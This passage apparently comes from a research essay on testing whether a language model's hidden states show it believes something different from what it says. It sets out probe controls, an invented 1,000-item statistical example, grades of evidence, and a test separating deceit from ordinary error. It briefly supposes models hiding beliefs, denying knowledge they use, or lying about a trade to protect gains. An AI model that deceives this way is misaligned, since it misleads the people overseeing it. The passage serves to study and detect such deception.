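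| Failed transfer | Held-out topics, tasks and formats | The probe stays accurate at its threshold | Accuracy falls towards chance |
| Negation | Both versions of each statement | Readings are right and add up to about 1 | Both versions get the same label |
| Rival properties | Cases where truth, the rival and the model's view differ | The probe follows the model's view | The probe follows the rival |
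| Unused information | Pushes and erasures, compared with random ones | Answers change as predicted, in both directions | Effects match random pushes or only favour one word |
| Ordinary error | The same filters on sincere items | Clearly more disagreements survive on the test items | About as many survive on both |
| Unreliable detector | Known lies and honest denials | It separates them | It flags both or neither |

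A model may hold a contrary belief even when a control fails. Transfer may be poor because the probe itself is flawed, and pushing the model's activations along a direction may have little effect because the direction was poorly chosen. In those cases, the disagreement is no longer evidence of a contrary belief.

Anyone who can prompt a model can test different wordings, negated questions and repeated samples, and can train classifiers on the questions and answers. Exact margins require answer probabilities, but sampling gives an estimate. The probe, its shuffled-label version and the tests of rival properties require access to hidden states. Interventions also require the ability to change those states while the model runs. Outsiders can still test how much of a closed model's success can be predicted from an open model's hidden states.

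### An invented example with 1,000 items

Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 statements and finds 180 on which the probe and the answer disagree. These numbers are invented. The controls reduce the count as follows:

| Step | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Initial disagreements | – | 180 |
| Refit the answer threshold | 95 | 85 |
| Require high confidence on both sides | 40 | 45 |
| Rephrase and negate the statement | 20 | 25 |

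Error could explain many of the 25 disagreements that survive all three filters. The researcher also applies the filters to statements on which the model has no apparent reason to say anything but what it believes, and 2% of these survive as disagreements. Error alone should therefore leave about 20 disagreements in every 1,000 statements.

If the true error rate is 2%, the number of survivors has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or 4.4, so chance would produce 25 or more about 15% of the time. The error rate is also an estimate. If it came from 1,000 sincere items, the 95% interval for the excess over 20 runs from about −8 to 18 items. Twenty-five survivors are therefore no evidence of divergence.

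If there were 60 survivors instead, the excess would be 40, with an interval of about 23 to 57, so ordinary error could not plausibly explain it. The test items would contain something that the sincere ones lack. Determining whether it is a contrary belief would require the remaining controls, especially those for rival properties and use.

This comparison works only if the sincere items match the test items in difficulty, format and the share of true statements. If the test items are harder, error alone might leave 40 or 60 survivors. The sincere sample also has to be large. Four survivors among 200 sincere items also gives a rate of 2%, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.5% to 5%, or between 5 and 50 expected errors among the test items.

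The filters may also discard real cases, so 25 survivors don't show that the model hides nothing. Known lies can help here. If the filters keep a share k of known lies and a share e of sincere items, and a share s of the test items survives, the estimated rate of divergence is

(s − e)/(k − e)

With k = 0.50, 60 survivors give 0.04/0.48, or about 8% of all items. Twenty-five give about 1%, with an interval that includes zero.

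### One item or a rate

The result with 60 survivors supports the claim that this model diverges on more of these items than would be expected from error alone. About 20 of the 60 are probably errors, but the count doesn't show which, so someone who picked one and called it a hidden belief would have about a one-in-three chance of picking an error.

A claim about a single item needs a much lower error rate. Suppose 40 real cases survive the filters and the researcher wants to be 95% sure about any one of them. The filters can then let through only about two errors per 1,000 items, a tenth of the rate in the example. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is that low, the researcher would need to test about 1,500 sincere items and find no survivors.

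More readings of the same item help less than one might expect, because their errors are related. If n paraphrases have errors with an average correlation ρ, they are worth about

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent readings. Ten paraphrases with a correlation of 0.8 are worth only 1.2. Different kinds of evidence are more useful, such as the model acting on the contrary belief in another task, or an intervention that changes its answer to that particular question.

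### Does this ask too much?

People attribute hidden beliefs to each other on far less evidence. If a man says the ice is safe but walks around the pond, his friends conclude that he doubts it, without measuring his brain states or using a control group.

That inference relies on what observers already know about him, such as that he wants to stay dry. Herrmann and Levinstein make a similar point about measuring beliefs with money. Suppose a person states a probability x for some event and receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it happens and 1 − x² if it doesn't. The person expects to earn the most by stating the probability they really hold, so they have a reason to state it if they want the money. A language model can't receive the payment, and it's unclear whether it would care. It also lacks the shared history that makes other people's behaviour easy to interpret.

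A looser standard wouldn't necessarily favour the probe either. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) measures belief by behaviour, in line with the philosopher Schwitzgebel's proposal that a model believes something if it consistently says so when asked directly. By that standard, a model that consistently answers "true" believes the statement, regardless of the probe's output.

The objection is right that behaviour can be good evidence. A model that denies knowing a user's gender but uses it when translating resembles the man at the pond, and that case is persuasive without a probe. It's also right that researchers shouldn't have to pass every control before they report anything. Herrmann and Levinstein treat their criteria for belief (accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects and use) as matters of degree. Claims can be graded in a similar way:

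| Claim | Controls passed | What the researcher can say |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable | Text, difficulty and shuffled-label baselines; held-out items | The hidden states carry information about truth that the answers don't reflect |
| Used | Interventions compared with random ones | That information affects what the model does |
| Stable | Wordings, negation, repeated samples; held-out tasks and formats | The probe and the answer keep their opposite verdicts when only the presentation changes |
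| Belief-like | All of the above, plus rival properties, sincere items and known cases | The model represents the statement as false while stating that it is true |

A probe might give steady readings of information that the model doesn't use, or the model might use information in only one format. Researchers should therefore say which grade their results support, "used", "stable" or both, since neither implies the other.

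How strong a claim has to be depends on its purpose. Cooney and colleagues distinguish between using a detector as one of several auditing tools and using it to say, with at least 95% confidence, that a model does not believe it has some dangerous goal. Decodable information may be enough to choose which conversations a person should read, but a claim about what the model does not believe needs the belief-like grade and a low measured error rate.

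Even a result that looks like belief doesn't establish deceit. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* proposes comparing two falsehoods: denying a trade that happened and admitting to one that didn't. Only the denial protects the model's gains. If the model favours the denial much more than the false admission, its preference may depend on what it gains by misleading someone. If it favours both about equally, it may just be prone to false answers in general.
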